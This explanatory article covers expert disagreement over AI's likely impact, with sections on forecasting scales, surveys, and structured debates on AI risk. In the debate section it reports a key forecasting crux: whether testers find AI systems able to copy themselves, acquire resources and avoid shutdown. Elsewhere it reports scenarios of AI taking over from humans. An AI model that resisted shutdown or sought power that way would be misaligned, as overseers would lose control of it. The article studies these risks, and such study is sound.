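# Why experts disagree about how much AI will matter, and how far forecasts about an unprecedented technology can be trusted

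## What experts disagree about when they compare AI with the internet

Artificial intelligence (AI) is software that does tasks normally requiring human thought, such as answering questions, writing, programming and planning. The current debate is mostly about large language models, which learn patterns from huge amounts of text and then produce new text, computer code or actions on request. Economists, computer scientists and professional forecasters differ widely in their estimates of how much these systems will change society. Economists almost uniformly expect AI to affect economic growth by less than 3% a year, while estimates from people close to the industry go as high as 30%, according to Asterisk's *Why can't technologists and economists agree on AI?* (2026).

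People often state their view by comparing AI with the internet, which most of them have watched spread. The comparison is convenient but imprecise, because someone who calls AI "a revolution comparable to the internet" may be talking about how large its effect will be, how fast that effect will come, or whether AI is the same kind of thing as earlier inventions. Answering one of these questions settles very little about the others.

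### Size, speed and kind

How large the internet's effect was depends on what one counts. By the usual measure, economic growth, the spread of broadband added about one percentage point a year in the US in the late 1990s, according to the Bennett School of Public Policy's *Why we won’t live in an ‘AI economy’* (2026). Even so, the economist Paul Krugman doubts that the internet's benefits were exceptionally large compared with those of less glamorous inventions such as the washing machine, which about one in five US households had around 1920 and almost everyone had or could use by 1970. For a reader who agrees with Krugman, "as big as the internet" is a fairly modest claim. Growth figures also leave out some benefits. Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026) suggests that if AI-based medical research gave the average living person several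 more decades of health, that might matter more for human well-being than any change in total output.

Experts can also agree about how much AI will eventually change and disagree only about how soon. *Is AI as Normal Technology a misnomer?* tentatively reads one supposedly cautious view of AI as a forecast of gradual progress, over a few decades, towards machines that can replace much of what human brains now do. On that reading, the change would be slow but larger than any before it, including the Industrial Revolution.

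The hardest disagreement to pin down is whether AI differs in kind from the internet. Earlier machines did what their makers specified, and when a program misbehaved, the programmer could look for the mistake in the instructions. Ethan Zuckerman, who has programmed for over 40 years, argues in Prospect's *Artificial intelligence isn’t magic. It’s just weird* (2025) that large AI systems differ because developers do not program them line by line and struggle to understand and constrain what results. Nielsen goes much further in *How Big Is AI?* He describes a range from tools, through economic revolutions, to the arrival of a different tier of mind, and argues that AI might reach that last stage but the internet never could have. Zuckerman could be entirely right even if Nielsen is wrong, because an unpredictable technology can still be a tool.

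### The Technological Richter Scale

Nate Silver, an American statistician best known for election forecasts, proposed a ten-level scale for comparing the power of inventions in his book *On the Edge*. He called it the Technological Richter Scale. As on the earthquake scale, each level is about ten times as powerful as the one below it, and higher levels are rarer. Level 6 includes inventions ranging from Post-it notes to the video recorder. The debate about AI concerns the levels above that, which Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in full in *AI and the Technological Richter Scale*.

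| Level | What Silver means by it | His examples |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | A leading invention of its decade that measurably changes everyday life | Credit cards (low 7), social media (high 7) |
| 8 | A candidate for technology of the century, disruptive across society | Automobiles, electricity, the internet |
| 9 | One of the handful of inventions that changed the course of history | Fire, the wheel, agriculture, the printing press, arguably nuclear weapons |
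| 10 | The start of a new epoch for humanity and the planet | AI taking the dominant position on Earth from humans |

The internet and electricity are both at level 8 on this scale, so "like the internet" and "like electricity" count as the same answer. This can hide a good deal of disagreement, because many people would mean quite different things by the two comparisons. When Mowshowitz, a blogger who writes about AI, polled his followers, electricity easily beat both the internet and the automobile.

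Silver's levels don't measure how quickly an invention changes life or whether the change is good. For example, he puts nuclear weapons at 9 because they were the first invention with the potential to destroy humanity. He defines the lower levels by how much an invention changes life, but his main example of level 10 depends on who is in charge. Anyone who thinks AI will always remain a tool has therefore ruled out much of level 10 before estimating any of AI's effects.

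Researchers now use the scale in surveys, with the levels reworded as technology of the decade, century, millennium and epoch. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that in spring 2026 the experts on one panel gave level 8 a higher probability for 2040 than any other level.

### Three positions

Daron Acemoglu, an MIT economist who won the Nobel prize in 2024, is the best-known proponent of the view that AI will matter less than the internet did, at least for the coming decade. He expects AI to raise total factor productivity (output per unit of labour and capital combined) by roughly 0.55% over ten years, as Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *Nobel Laureate Daron Acemoglu on the ‘brainless’ AI discourse*. Spread evenly, that is a little over 0.05 percentage points a year. Broadband contributed about one point a year at its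 height, nearly twenty times as much, but the comparison is rough because the two figures measure different things.

Acemoglu's reasoning is mostly arithmetic. He expects AI to affect few workers and to save only a limited amount where it does. In *No need to run from the robots*, he told Partridge that he would be proved wrong by a much bigger cost saving, a reason to think AI will affect more than 5% of workers, or something revolutionary such as a cure for all cancer. His estimate looks most vulnerable to the last of these. The economic historian Carl-Benedikt Frey, in an interview with the World Economic Forum (2026), observed that automation alone since 1800 would have left the world with productive farms and cheap textiles but no aeroplanes, vaccines or computers. An estimate based on doing existing work more cheaply will miss gains of that sort, if AI delivers them.

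AI's differences from the internet can also be a reason to expect less of it. Social Europe's *AI Productivity Growth Won't Match the Computer Revolution* argues that AI will probably disappoint because it automates something fundamentally different from what the personal computer and the internet automated, and creates a bottleneck that they largely avoided.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, hold the middle position, though many people have misunderstood the title of their paper, *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They count electricity and the internet as "normal", and use the word to reject the picture of AI as something like a separate species, a highly autonomous and perhaps superintelligent being. They expect AI to transform the economy and society over decades. In a later guide to the paper, they protest that only people inside the "Silicon Valley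 bubble" could mistake this view for scepticism.

Their main reason is that benefits and harms arise when people put AI to use, and use changes slowly because workers have to learn new habits, firms reorganise and legislatures change laws. Narayanan and Kapoor expect gradual effects even if the technology keeps improving rapidly, so they found it strange that their essay won new readers after GPT-5, a model from the company OpenAI, disappointed people in 2025. They decline to forecast what follows the world they describe. They write that at the dawn of the Industrial Revolution it would have made sense to prepare for an industrial world, but trying to predict computers would have been futile. It is therefore fair to place them at level 8 for the coming decades, but placing them there for any later period is a guess.

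The management writers Hamel and Zanini (2026) reach a similar estimate without the theory. In *Closing the AI Hype Gap*, they expect AI to have an impact on the scale of the internet, which they present as a correction to exaggerated claims. Mowshowitz, by contrast, uses "only internet big" to describe a world in which AI fizzles, and he thinks that models of the GPT-4 generation had already guaranteed that much impact.

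The most detailed version of the claim that AI will matter far more than the internet appears in *AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025 (Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen and colleagues, 2025). It predicts that the impact of superhuman AI over the next decade will exceed that of the Industrial Revolution. Daniel Kokotajlo is a former OpenAI researcher, and Eli Lifland has led the rankings of a forecasting competition run by RAND, a research institute. The prediction rests on a feedback loop in which AI companies use their systems to speed up AI research, which produces better systems that speed it up further.

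Kokotajlo and colleagues quantify the loop with a "progress multiplier". A multiplier of 1.5 means a company with AI help makes as much progress on algorithms in one week as it otherwise would in a week and a half. In their scenario, a fictional company reaches 1.5 in early 2026 and about 3 in January 2027, and by the end of that year its systems surpass all humans at all tasks. The multiplier includes the time experiments take, and they accept that research would eventually meet diminishing returns and physical limits. They thought the climb during 2027 might plausibly go about five times faster or slower. 2027 was their single most likely year for human-level AI, but their median estimates were somewhat later.

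Narayanan and Kapoor answer that even self-improving AI would run into external obstacles that no improvement in its design can remove. Whether AI can improve itself is therefore not a question whose answer would substantially change their larger view. Yet they concede in a footnote to the guide that their thesis is more likely to be wrong if AI achieves such self-improvement. That concession is in tension with their argument, and it suggests that self-improvement matters more to the dispute than they usually acknowledge.

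### Capability, diffusion and effect

Any forecast of AI's importance depends on capability, diffusion and effects on society. Capability is what a system can do when someone tests it. Diffusion is the spread of the technology into everyday use by people, firms and governments. That use then affects society, through changes in areas such as output, jobs, health and politics. For example, an AI system can pass the bar exam, but Narayanan points out in *AI as Normal Technology*, a set of slides for the World Bank, that lawyers do not spend their days answering bar exam questions. People outside a law firm benefit only if the firm has a reliable product, its lawyers change how they work, and clients get better or cheaper advice as a result.

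Each link needs different evidence. Narayanan uses test scores for new AI methods, experiments on users' performance for products, surveys for early adoption, and economic statistics for the later stage in which organisations adapt. Mixing up these stages causes a lot of confusion. A company can deploy a new model by giving hundreds of millions of people access to it on the day of its release, but measuring diffusion requires finding out how many of them use it, for how long and for what.

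AI's capabilities have advanced fastest. As of December 2026, the leading systems write software, carry out long computer tasks with little supervision, and produce original mathematics. AI has solved several famous open problems in the field. METR, an organisation that tests AI, measures systems by how long their tasks would take a human expert. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, in May 2026 a preview of Anthropic's model Mythos could complete software tasks that would take an expert about three hours, with an 80% success rate. Newer models often finish work that would take a skilled person a day or more.

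In *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?* (2026), the economists Moll and Imas believe that an explosion in AI capabilities is already happening, but they still think economic growth above 10% a year is extremely unlikely within 10 to 15 years. Narayanan likewise expects most knowledge work (work done mainly with information) to be done through AI. He notes that most of it is already done through the internet, which took a few decades to reach that point and had only small effects on productivity.

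The loop that Kokotajlo and colleagues describe runs inside AI companies, so it depends less on diffusion than it may seem. It can start once a single laboratory uses its own systems well, even if hospitals and law firms are slow to adopt AI. In their scenario, the US Department of Defense also adopts AI slowly because of its bureaucracy. It is unclear how much a very capable laboratory could change in a world that has not yet adapted to its products.

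### Reading a probability forecast

Experts often state their views as probabilities, using terms such as "base rate" and "prior". Suppose a commuter wonders whether her train will be late. It was late on 20 of the last 100 mornings, so the base rate of lateness, meaning its frequency among comparable past cases, is 20%. This is a sensible prior, the probability she gives to lateness before she looks outside.

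Then she sees snow. It snowed on 10 of those 100 mornings, and the train was late on 6 of the 10. So it snowed on 30% of the mornings when the train was late (6 of 20) and 5% of the mornings when it was on time (4 of 80). Statisticians call the ratio of these two percentages, which is six, the likelihood ratio. Multiplying her prior odds of lateness, 1 to 4, by six gives odds of 6 to 4, or a probability of 60%.

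She can't tell from one morning whether 60% was a good forecast. But if she records a forecast every day, she can check whether the train is late on about 60% of the days when she said 60%. Forecasts that match outcomes in this way are calibrated. Calibration isn't enough, because if the train is late on 20% of mornings, someone who says 20% every day will be calibrated but won't reflect the higher chance of a delay when it snows. A good forecaster also gives higher probabilities to events that happen than to events that don't. *Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Expert Forecasters* (2025) calls this resolution and lists it beside calibration.

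Forecasters have no long record of cases like AI to draw on, so they have to decide which past events are comparable. The internet, the Industrial Revolution and the rise of the human species suggest very different priors. If the evidence that follows is weak, people who start with very different priors are right to keep disagreeing, which is how Asterisk explains why economists and technologists have failed to persuade each other.

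Probabilities also show where two forecasts actually conflict. Narayanan and Kapoor describe what they consider the median outcome but attach no numbers to it. A reader could accept gradual change as the median and still see a one-in-five chance of something far larger.

A forecaster can also assign a probability to each of the three links, conditional on the one before it. Suppose two people both give a 90% chance that AI will be able to do most office work by 2040. One gives an 80% chance that firms will then adopt it widely, and a 70% chance that wide adoption will change society more than the internet did, so the chance of all three is about 50%. The other gives 40% and 30% for the last two links, which brings the total to about 11%. They could agree about what every new model can do and still disagree just as much, because they differ over adoption and its effects.

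## Surveys of what experts expect

Surveys are the most direct way to find out how widely experts hold each of these views. The Forecasting Research Institute has surveyed experts almost every month since June 2025 through the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), whose members forecast AI's progress, use and effects on society. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes LEAP as the first survey to follow the same AI experts continuously, so it can show whether individuals change their minds.

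In the first three rounds, 339 experts took part: 76 computer scientists, 76 employees of AI companies, 68 economists and 119 people who work on AI policy. The institute looked for people policymakers would be likely to consult, such as highly cited scientists and think-tank researchers. It puts the same questions to about 1,400 members of the American public and about 60 superforecasters, people with a record of unusually accurate forecasts, mostly on geopolitics.

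Each round has five or six questions, with background data and rules for deciding later who was right. Some questions ask for a probability. Others ask for a low, middle and high estimate of a quantity, such as the share of work done with AI. The respondent should see a one-in-four chance that the truth will fall below the low estimate and a one-in-four chance that it will exceed the high one. Experts earn about $2,000 a year for taking part, and the institute adds prizes for accuracy. In the early rounds the median expert spent 44 minutes on each survey, far longer than most opinion polls take. Prizes are a weaker incentive on questions about 2040, because nobody will know the answers for well over a decade.

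### AI's expected level by 2040

The institute asked the panel in mid-2025, and again in April and May 2026, how likely AI was to reach each level of the Technological Richter Scale by 2040. The table shows the average level each group expected, counting only people who answered both times.

| Group | Mid-2025 | April–May 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 7.86 | 8.06 | +0.20 |
| Superforecasters | 7.50 | 7.89 | +0.39 |
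| Public | 7.18 | 7.25 | +0.07 |

In 2026 the experts on average gave a 35% probability to level 8 (where Silver puts the internet and electricity), 24% to level 9 and 11% to level 10, which left 30% for level 7 or below. The average expert therefore thought AI was as likely to rank above the internet by 2040 as to match it, and only slightly less likely to rank below it. Superforecasters divided their probability almost equally among the same three outcomes.

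Of the 264 experts and superforecasters who answered both times, 74% stayed within one level of their earlier forecast, 15% rose by more than one level and 11% fell by more than one. The largest change was in the level each person considered most likely. The share of experts who chose level 8 grew from 38% to 53%. The most common choice among superforecasters moved from level 7, the level of credit cards and social media, to level 8 by 2026.

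Even the experts' raised forecasts are well below what some heads of AI companies predict. Demis Hassabis, who leads Google DeepMind, said in August 2025 that AI's effect would be "10 times bigger than the Industrial Revolution, and maybe 10 times faster". LEAP gives the Industrial Revolution as an example of level 9, so an effect ten times bigger belongs at level 10, to which the experts gave about a one-in-nine chance.

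An average level near 8 can mislead, because each level is ten times as large as the one below. If a level 8 technology has a size of 1, a level 9 technology 10 and a level 10 technology 100, the experts' probabilities give an expected size of 0.35 × 1 + 0.24 × 10 + 0.11 × 100, or nearly 14. About four-fifths of that comes from the 11% chance of level 10. This calculation is crude, but it shows that two people who both expect something like the internet can differ greatly in how much they think is at stake, if one of them takes level 10 seriously and the other doesn't.

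People who give high forecasts don't necessarily welcome the result. When the Forecasting Research Institute asked about AI's overall effect on the United States over the next 20 years, 57.5% of experts and 69.8% of superforecasters expected it to be positive, compared with 42% of the public. The institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports that in the following round, in May and June 2026, experts and superforecasters also thought a major harmful event caused by AI was more likely than not by 2050.

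### When experts expect AGI

In spring 2026 the institute also asked about artificial general intelligence (AGI), a term with many definitions. LEAP defines AGI as a commercially available system that outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation. The system must do so on at least 90% of the economically useful tasks in each occupation, and cost no more than five times as much as human labour.

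The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system existed. If that happened, the median expert expected it in 2050, with a 25% chance of it happening by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. The superforecasters' median was 2047.

These dates assume that AGI will arrive this century. An expert who held both median views would put the chance of AGI by 2050 at 40% (half of 80%), and the chance would not reach 50% until the late 2050s. Saying that "experts expect AGI by 2050" therefore slightly exaggerates what they said.

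The same arithmetic gives about a 20% chance that AGI will arrive by 2039, but the experts gave AI a 35% chance of reaching level 9 or 10 by 2040. The comparison is rough because it sets a median against an average, but it suggests that many of them think AI could matter more than the internet before it can do every office job. Doubting that AGI is near therefore doesn't rule out large effects from weaker systems.

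### Doubt and disagreement

Two panels can have the same average forecast of level 8 for very different reasons. On an unsure panel, every member gives a 50% chance to level 7 and a 50% chance to level 9. On a divided panel, half the members are certain of level 7 and the other half are certain of level 9. No one on either panel gives level 8 any chance. The unsure panel can only wait for better evidence. On the divided panel, half the members are certain of something false, and they might learn a good deal by working out why the others disagree with them.

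Murphy and colleagues measured how far LEAP resembles each of these. For the questions on which experts gave three numbers, they fitted a curve to each expert's answer and combined all the curves into one. The spread of the combined curve, measured as variance, splits exactly into two parts:

total variance = average variance within each expert's forecast + variance between the experts' mean forecasts

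Across these questions, each expert's own uncertainty accounted for 49% of the total and disagreement between experts for 51%. The exact split depends on the shape of the curve the researchers chose, especially for extreme outcomes that the experts' three numbers don't describe. The questions were about quantities such as investment and electricity use, so the split may not hold for the Richter scale.

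For one of these questions, experts forecast the share of American working hours that would be spent using generative AI in 2030. The median forecast was 18%, up from about 4% in late 2024. A quarter of the experts said 9% or less, and another quarter said 30% or more. A typical expert's own range ran from 9% to 28%, nearly as wide as the spread across the panel. Experts disagreed more about what share of sales of newly approved drugs would come from AI-discovered drugs in 2040. The most optimistic quarter said 50% or more, and the least optimistic quarter said 10% or less.

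The experts' written reasons show that they can interpret the same events very differently. One thought nothing in the two and a half years since ChatGPT's release justified expecting rapid progress over the next five. Another called the last three years of progress "qualitatively immense" and thought the next five could bring highly autonomous systems.

Experts in LEAP mostly don't disagree along professional lines. Murphy and colleagues found only small differences between computer scientists, economists, industry staff and policy specialists. When they compared these groups in pairs, 7.8% of the comparisons showed a statistically significant difference, and chance alone would produce about 5%.

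That is a good reason not to explain a forecast by the forecaster's job, but it doesn't show that the professions agree. Each group is small enough that a moderate difference could go undetected. Many of the economists were also on the panel because they study AI, so they may think about it quite differently from economists in general. A separate survey of economists, which asked for growth forecasts under different assumptions about AI's progress, gives more direct evidence on that question.

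### How wording changes the answer

In 2023 AI Impacts, a research group, surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences. It asked some of them when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and their combined forecast gave a 50% chance of this by 2047. It asked others when machines would be able to do every occupation better and more cheaply, and their combined forecast didn't reach 50% until 2116.

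The 69-year gap is hard to justify. An occupation is more or less a collection of tasks, so a machine that can do every task should be able to do every occupation. Slow adoption shouldn't explain the difference either, because respondents were told to consider what would be feasible and ignore whether anyone would adopt it. Perhaps they answered from the mental picture that each word suggested, with "task" bringing to mind a test that a machine could pass and "occupation" a surgeon or teacher with responsibilities that are hard to list.

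The format of an answer can have an even larger effect when the event is remote. In a survey published in 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute asked people for the probability of human extinction by 2100. Those who answered in percentages gave a median of 5%. When the institute asked for odds in the form "1 in X" and listed familiar rare events for comparison, such as being struck by lightning, the median was 1 in 15 million, which is 750,000 times lower. Probably neither group had a settled number in mind before being asked.

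No one has shown that LEAP's answers are nearly this fragile. Its members are better informed, spend longer on each question and see relevant data before answering. But dates from different surveys are comparable only if their definitions match. LEAP's definition of AGI excludes physical work and allows the system to cost five times as much as a person, so in those respects it is easier to meet than one that requires machines to do every task more cheaply than people. LEAP's experts still gave a slightly later date than the AI researchers who answered the question about tasks.

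LEAP has also had trouble with wording. In the first round, its members read three descriptions of what AI might do by the end of 2030. In the slow scenario, AI can handle about half of the freelance programming jobs that would take an experienced person a working day, and robots in some homes can load a dishwasher. In the rapid scenario, AI writes novels worthy of a Pulitzer Prize, outperforms any human software engineer and develops new cures for cancer. The institute reported that the average expert gave the rapid scenario a 23% chance and the slow one 28%.

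Critics objected that the slow scenario assumed a lot of progress, which left no suitable option for anyone who expected less. A LEAP researcher replied that panel members only had to choose the closest scenario, so "slow" also covered anything slower. The researcher added that some members thought the slow scenario had already arrived. The reply is reasonable, but if experts disagree about whether a scenario describes the present, their answers mix a forecast with a judgment about today's AI.

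A more serious criticism came from a commenter on the institute's announcement, *Introducing LEAP the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, who thought the results had been "quite significantly misreported". The institute had asked what percentage of LEAP's members would choose each scenario at the end of 2030, not how likely each scenario was. These are different quantities, just as a candidate whom pollsters expect to win 55% of the vote may have a 90% chance of winning the election. An expert who was almost sure of moderate progress could still predict that 23% of colleagues would call it rapid.

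In December 2025 the institute corrected its report to say that the average expert expects 23% of the panel to choose the rapid scenario. The researcher defended the question's format, arguing that a later vote by the panel lets the institute score the forecasts and reward accuracy. That is an advantage, but readers still can't infer from the 23% how probable experts think rapid progress is. The later AGI question also depends on the panel's future opinion, but it avoids this problem by asking for the probability that more than half the members will agree.

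### What AI company staff and the public expect

In August 2026 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, asked 1,334 of its own staff and 10,980 American adults mostly the same questions about AI. In *The AI expectations gap*, Sacher, Cotter and colleagues (2026) wanted to know whether people disagree about AI's effects because they expect different capabilities or because they expect those capabilities to spread differently. Respondents saw a list of eight tasks, from writing routine emails to making a scientific discovery worthy of a Nobel prize, and estimated when AI would be able to do each as well as a skilled professional.

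Staff and the public gave similar answers about what AI could already do, but their expectations for 2030 were far apart. Ninety-one percent of staff thought AI would be capable of a Nobel-level discovery by then, compared with 39% of the public. More than half of the staff thought AI could handle at least four-fifths of their current job by 2030, compared with 5% of American workers.

Among staff and the public alike, people who expected AI to take over more of their own work also expected higher unemployment, and the link was about equally strong in both groups. The two groups seem to agree roughly on how AI would affect jobs, so much of their disagreement in this survey is about how much AI will be able to do.

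Their agreement about the present is less complete than it looks. Among adults who use AI at work, 26% said it cuts the time a task takes to a quarter or less, compared with 59% of Anthropic's staff. Someone whose day's work now takes two hours has reason to expect more from the next model than someone who has seen smaller savings, even if they agree about which tasks AI can do. Anthropic is also an unusual workplace, where AI agents now work six times as many hours as the human employees, according to *How AI Is Reshaping Work* (CTB with Zhou Zhou, 2026).

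The researchers also used Anthropic's own economic model to convert each person's answers into a growth rate for 2030. *2030년까지 AI의 발전 기대에 대한 차이 연구* (Park 2026), a Korean summary of the survey, gives medians of 5.4% for the public and 17.1% for staff, with beliefs about time savings accounting for the largest part of the gap. Few respondents can have had such figures in mind. The figures are what their beliefs would imply if Anthropic's model were right, and even the public's median is higher than the growth most economists expect.

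Park explains that the two surveys differed slightly. The public could answer "don't know", and between 12% and 21% did so, depending on the question. The researchers left those people out when they calculated percentages. Including them would lower the share who expected a Nobel-level discovery from 39% to between 31% and 34%. Staff could skip a question but couldn't answer "don't know". The public sample was also drawn from people who had signed up for online polls, so it missed adults who don't use the internet. These differences fall far short of explaining the gap between 39% and 91%. A repeat of the public survey in September produced a similar growth figure, but the share expecting a Nobel-level discovery had risen to 44%.

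### Who answers

Anthropic's staff may expect more from AI because they know more about it. They may also have joined Anthropic because they already expected a lot from AI. Either explanation would produce the same survey result, and a single survey of people who already work there can't distinguish between them. The same problem affects every survey of AI experts, because people who think a technology won't matter much are less likely to spend a career on it.

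Experts also choose whether to respond. The institute's lists of potential LEAP members held about 4,000 names, and the share who took part ranged from about 3% in industry to 11% in policy. About 28% of the experts who responded had ties to effective altruism, a movement whose members often work on the risks of advanced AI, compared with 14% of those invited. The institute defined such ties broadly, including anyone whose work focuses on AI safety. Employees of the leading AI laboratories made up 8% of respondents, compared with 18% of those invited. If both groups expect more from AI than other experts do, the two distortions partly cancel out.

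Murphy and colleagues corrected for this by giving less weight to answers from overrepresented groups and more weight to answers from underrepresented ones, until the panel resembled the people they had invited in age, education, affiliation and several other respects. The main results barely changed, which is good evidence that neither group is driving LEAP's averages.

However, reweighting corrects only for characteristics that the researchers recorded. If economists who find AI exciting are more likely than others of the same age and background to spend 44 minutes a month answering questions about it, adjusting for age or employer will not remove that bias. Researchers also cannot use reweighting to find out what the people on the original list would have believed if they had gone into another field.

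The superforecasters offer a partial check on the experts' forecasts, because they qualified by forecasting other subjects accurately and needed no interest in AI. In mid-2025 their forecasts of AI's impact were about a third of a level lower than the experts'. By spring 2026 that gap had halved, and the two groups gave nearly identical probabilities for the top three levels. This makes it harder to dismiss the experts' forecasts as the enthusiasm of people who chose to work on AI.

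But the superforecasters could see the experts' forecasts before revising their own. The institute published the experts' first forecasts in November 2025, about five months before it asked the question again, and panel members can compare their answers with everyone else's. The superforecasters' average rose to 7.89, almost exactly where the experts had started. They may have been responding to AI's progress, to the experts' opinion or to both. Their record of accuracy comes mostly from questions that were settled within a year or so.

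## Structured debates and analyses of the arguments

Surveys don't show whether experts would change their minds after a long argument with someone who disagrees. The Forecasting Research Institute tested this in April and May 2023. It brought together 22 people with sharply opposed views about AI, had them debate for eight weeks, and compared their forecasts before and after. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues reported the results in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* in March 2024, and the journal *Risk Analysis* published a later version, *Belief updating in AI-risk debates*, in 2025.

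The participants debated whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, but that risk is only part of AI's significance. The institute defined such a catastrophe as human extinction, or a collapse lasting at least a million years that left fewer than a million people alive or a world economy smaller than $1 trillion a year. Someone can think this almost impossible and still expect AI to transform society. The sceptics' median forecast was a 90% chance that by 2100 AI would outperform humans at thinking in more than 95% of economically relevant fields, and the other side's was 88%.

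### Eight weeks of argument

The 11 sceptics had all taken part in the institute's 2022 forecasting tournament, where they gave good reasons for putting the chance of AI causing extinction by 2100 below 1%. Nine were superforecasters and two were specialists. The 11 "concerned" participants were AI safety researchers and generalists who knew the subject well, and the institute expected them to give the catastrophe more than a 10% chance. It found them partly through staff at Open Philanthropy, the foundation that paid for the project.

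The institute asked the sceptics to read a series of essays on why this century might be decisive for humanity, and most of them also put questions to specialists from DeepMind and elsewhere. All participants debated on an online forum, and every two weeks each had a video call with someone from the other side. On these calls they summarised each other's views and looked for questions that would be settled by 2030 and whose answers could change their minds. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31 hours.

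The sceptics' median probability of catastrophe rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the concerned group's fell from 25% to 20%. Even these small changes exaggerate how much anyone was persuaded. Of the six concerned participants who lowered their forecasts, three did so because governments and the public had started to take AI risk seriously after GPT-4's release. Only one of the six mentioned anything resembling an argument from the debate, a better understanding of how often other species have died out since humans arose.

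The participants mostly understood each other's arguments. When the institute asked everyone at the end for the best arguments on both sides, each group's account of its opponents' case mostly matched what the opponents had written. But one reader of the institute's summary noticed that the sceptics had left out an important part of the concerned group's case, the argument that many things would have to go right for humanity to survive. The sceptics argued that many things would have to go wrong for humanity to die out. Multiplying a series of probabilities gives a low risk of extinction on the sceptics' view and a high one on the concerned group's, so a person's estimate depends heavily on which outcome they treat as the default.

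### The search for a decisive question

Participants and researchers came up with about 250 possible cruxes. The institute collected ten-minute forecasts on 33 of them and longer forecasts on four questions. For each one, participants estimated how likely the event was and how likely a catastrophe would be if it happened. The researchers could then work out how likely each person would consider a catastrophe if the event didn't happen.

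The best crux was whether METR or a similar organisation would conclude by the end of 2030 that leading AI systems could copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. Two participants, under the aliases Blake and Yael, illustrate how this crux works.

| | Blake (sceptic) | Yael (concerned) | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of catastrophe now | 0.20% | 22.9% | 22.7 points |
| If testers find these abilities | 0.22% | 30.5% | 30.3 points |
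| If they don't | 0.196% | 19.4% | 19.2 points |

Blake thought there was a 15% chance that testers would find these abilities, and Yael thought 31.5%. Using a probability between these estimates, the expected gap is about one percentage point smaller than today's, a reduction of roughly 5%. The gap would narrow if testers did not find them, because Yael would worry less, but it would widen in percentage points if they did.

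No question with an answer by 2030 came close to explaining most of the disagreement. Part of the reason is arithmetic. A sceptic whose estimate is 0.1% can't consistently expect more than a 10% chance of moving to 1% or higher, because a 10% chance of believing 1% already accounts for the whole 0.1%. Someone with a very low estimate must therefore expect most news to change it little, even if they are open to changing their mind.

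The question that mattered most to each side was about its own experts. The sceptics' question was whether the typical superforecaster would put the risk of extinction at 5% or more by 2030. The concerned group's question was whether at least three of five named AI safety researchers would halve their estimates. Seven of the nine sceptics who considered the concerned group's question said the answer wouldn't affect their forecast at all.

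Economic growth was a poor crux. If the US economy grew by an average of 4% a year until 2030, the median person on either side wouldn't change their view of the risk. The groups did disagree about the chance that the world economy would grow by more than 15% in some year before 2070. The concerned group's median forecast was 43%, and the sceptics' was 2%. The lowest forecast in the concerned group, 15%, was higher than the highest among the sceptics, 11.2%.

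This is the project's most direct evidence about how large AI's effects might be, and the gap is very large. But participants disagreed about how such growth would affect the risk of catastrophe. Ten thought it would raise the risk, because it would reveal how powerful AI had become. Eight thought it would lower the risk, because people would have shown that they could control such powerful systems. The other four thought it would make no difference.

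### How the gap changes over a thousand years

At a participant's suggestion, the institute also asked about a wider range of harms caused by AI or its misuse over a much longer period. These included extinction, the loss of half the world's population, and a fall in average life satisfaction to below 4 out of 10. The table gives the median probability that at least one of these harms would happen in each period. The columns don't add up to exactly 100% because each figure is a separate median.

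| Period | Concerned | Sceptics |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2100 | 35% | 7.6% |
| 2100 to 2200 | 3% | 12% |
| 2200 to 3023 | 1% | 20% |
| Never in this time | 60% | 70% |

Over the whole period, the concerned group put the probability of serious harm at 40% and the sceptics put it at 30%. Rosenberg and colleagues take this as evidence that the two sides differ largely about timing, but the question had also become broader. For existential catastrophe by 2100, the concerned group's final median was more than 160 times the sceptics'. For the wider range of harms by the same date, it was less than five times as high. Much of the apparent agreement therefore comes from including milder harms, and the rest comes from the longer period.

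When the institute asked in what year AI would displace humans as the main force deciding the future, the concerned group's median answer was 2045 and the sceptics' was 2450. Three of the 11 sceptics said it would never happen. The sceptics expected many important tasks to keep needing people, as with self-driving cars, and expected physical skills to lag behind mental ones. They also gave a 20% chance that powerful AI would exist by 2100 without being widely deployed, compared with 4% for the concerned group. Narayanan and Kapoor make a similar argument about adoption. The disagreement about catastrophe is therefore partly about how quickly the world can adopt a powerful technology.

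### Test results that might change minds

METR and the institute looked at this link more directly in a 2025 pilot. They described hypothetical test results to eight people experienced in forecasting AI and ten superforecasters, and asked what each result would imply about the speed of AI progress and its effects on society.

They measured progress by "effective compute", which combines extra computing power with better methods. If a new model uses twice as much computing power as an old one, and its methods need half as much to get the same result, effective compute has risen fourfold. The main question was whether effective compute would grow as much in some two-year period before 2029 as it did in the six years from 2018 to 2024, which would mean AI was progressing three times as fast.

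The experts' median probability was 20% and the superforecasters' was 8%. When both groups assumed that AI had outperformed human researchers on month-long open-ended projects, the superforecasters' median rose to 18%, while the experts' hardly changed, at 20.5%. Such AI performance would therefore remove most of the disagreement about speed. High scores on a benchmark of day-long research tasks would change little, because many participants already expected them by 2027.

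The experts and superforecasters agreed about the speed of AI progress but not about its effects. The pilot asked about four extreme events, including a doubling or halving of the world's energy use within a year and a disaster on the scale of COVID-19. The experts' median forecast was above 18% for each event, and the superforecasters' was below 0.5%. When both groups assumed that AI progress had become three or ten times faster, their estimates rose, but the gap remained. The experts mostly assumed that such fast progress would mean AGI had arrived and would transform energy use, while the superforecasters expected physical limits and human intervention to prevent that transformation.

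With so few participants, replacing one or two of them could have changed these medians considerably. The experts were also unrepresentative, since METR chose people with technical research experience in AI or experience of forecasting it, and only one had a doctorate in computer science. METR calls the results suggestive, but they do show that a test of AI's capabilities can settle one dispute while doing little to resolve a larger one about its effects.

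### What podcast guests disagree about

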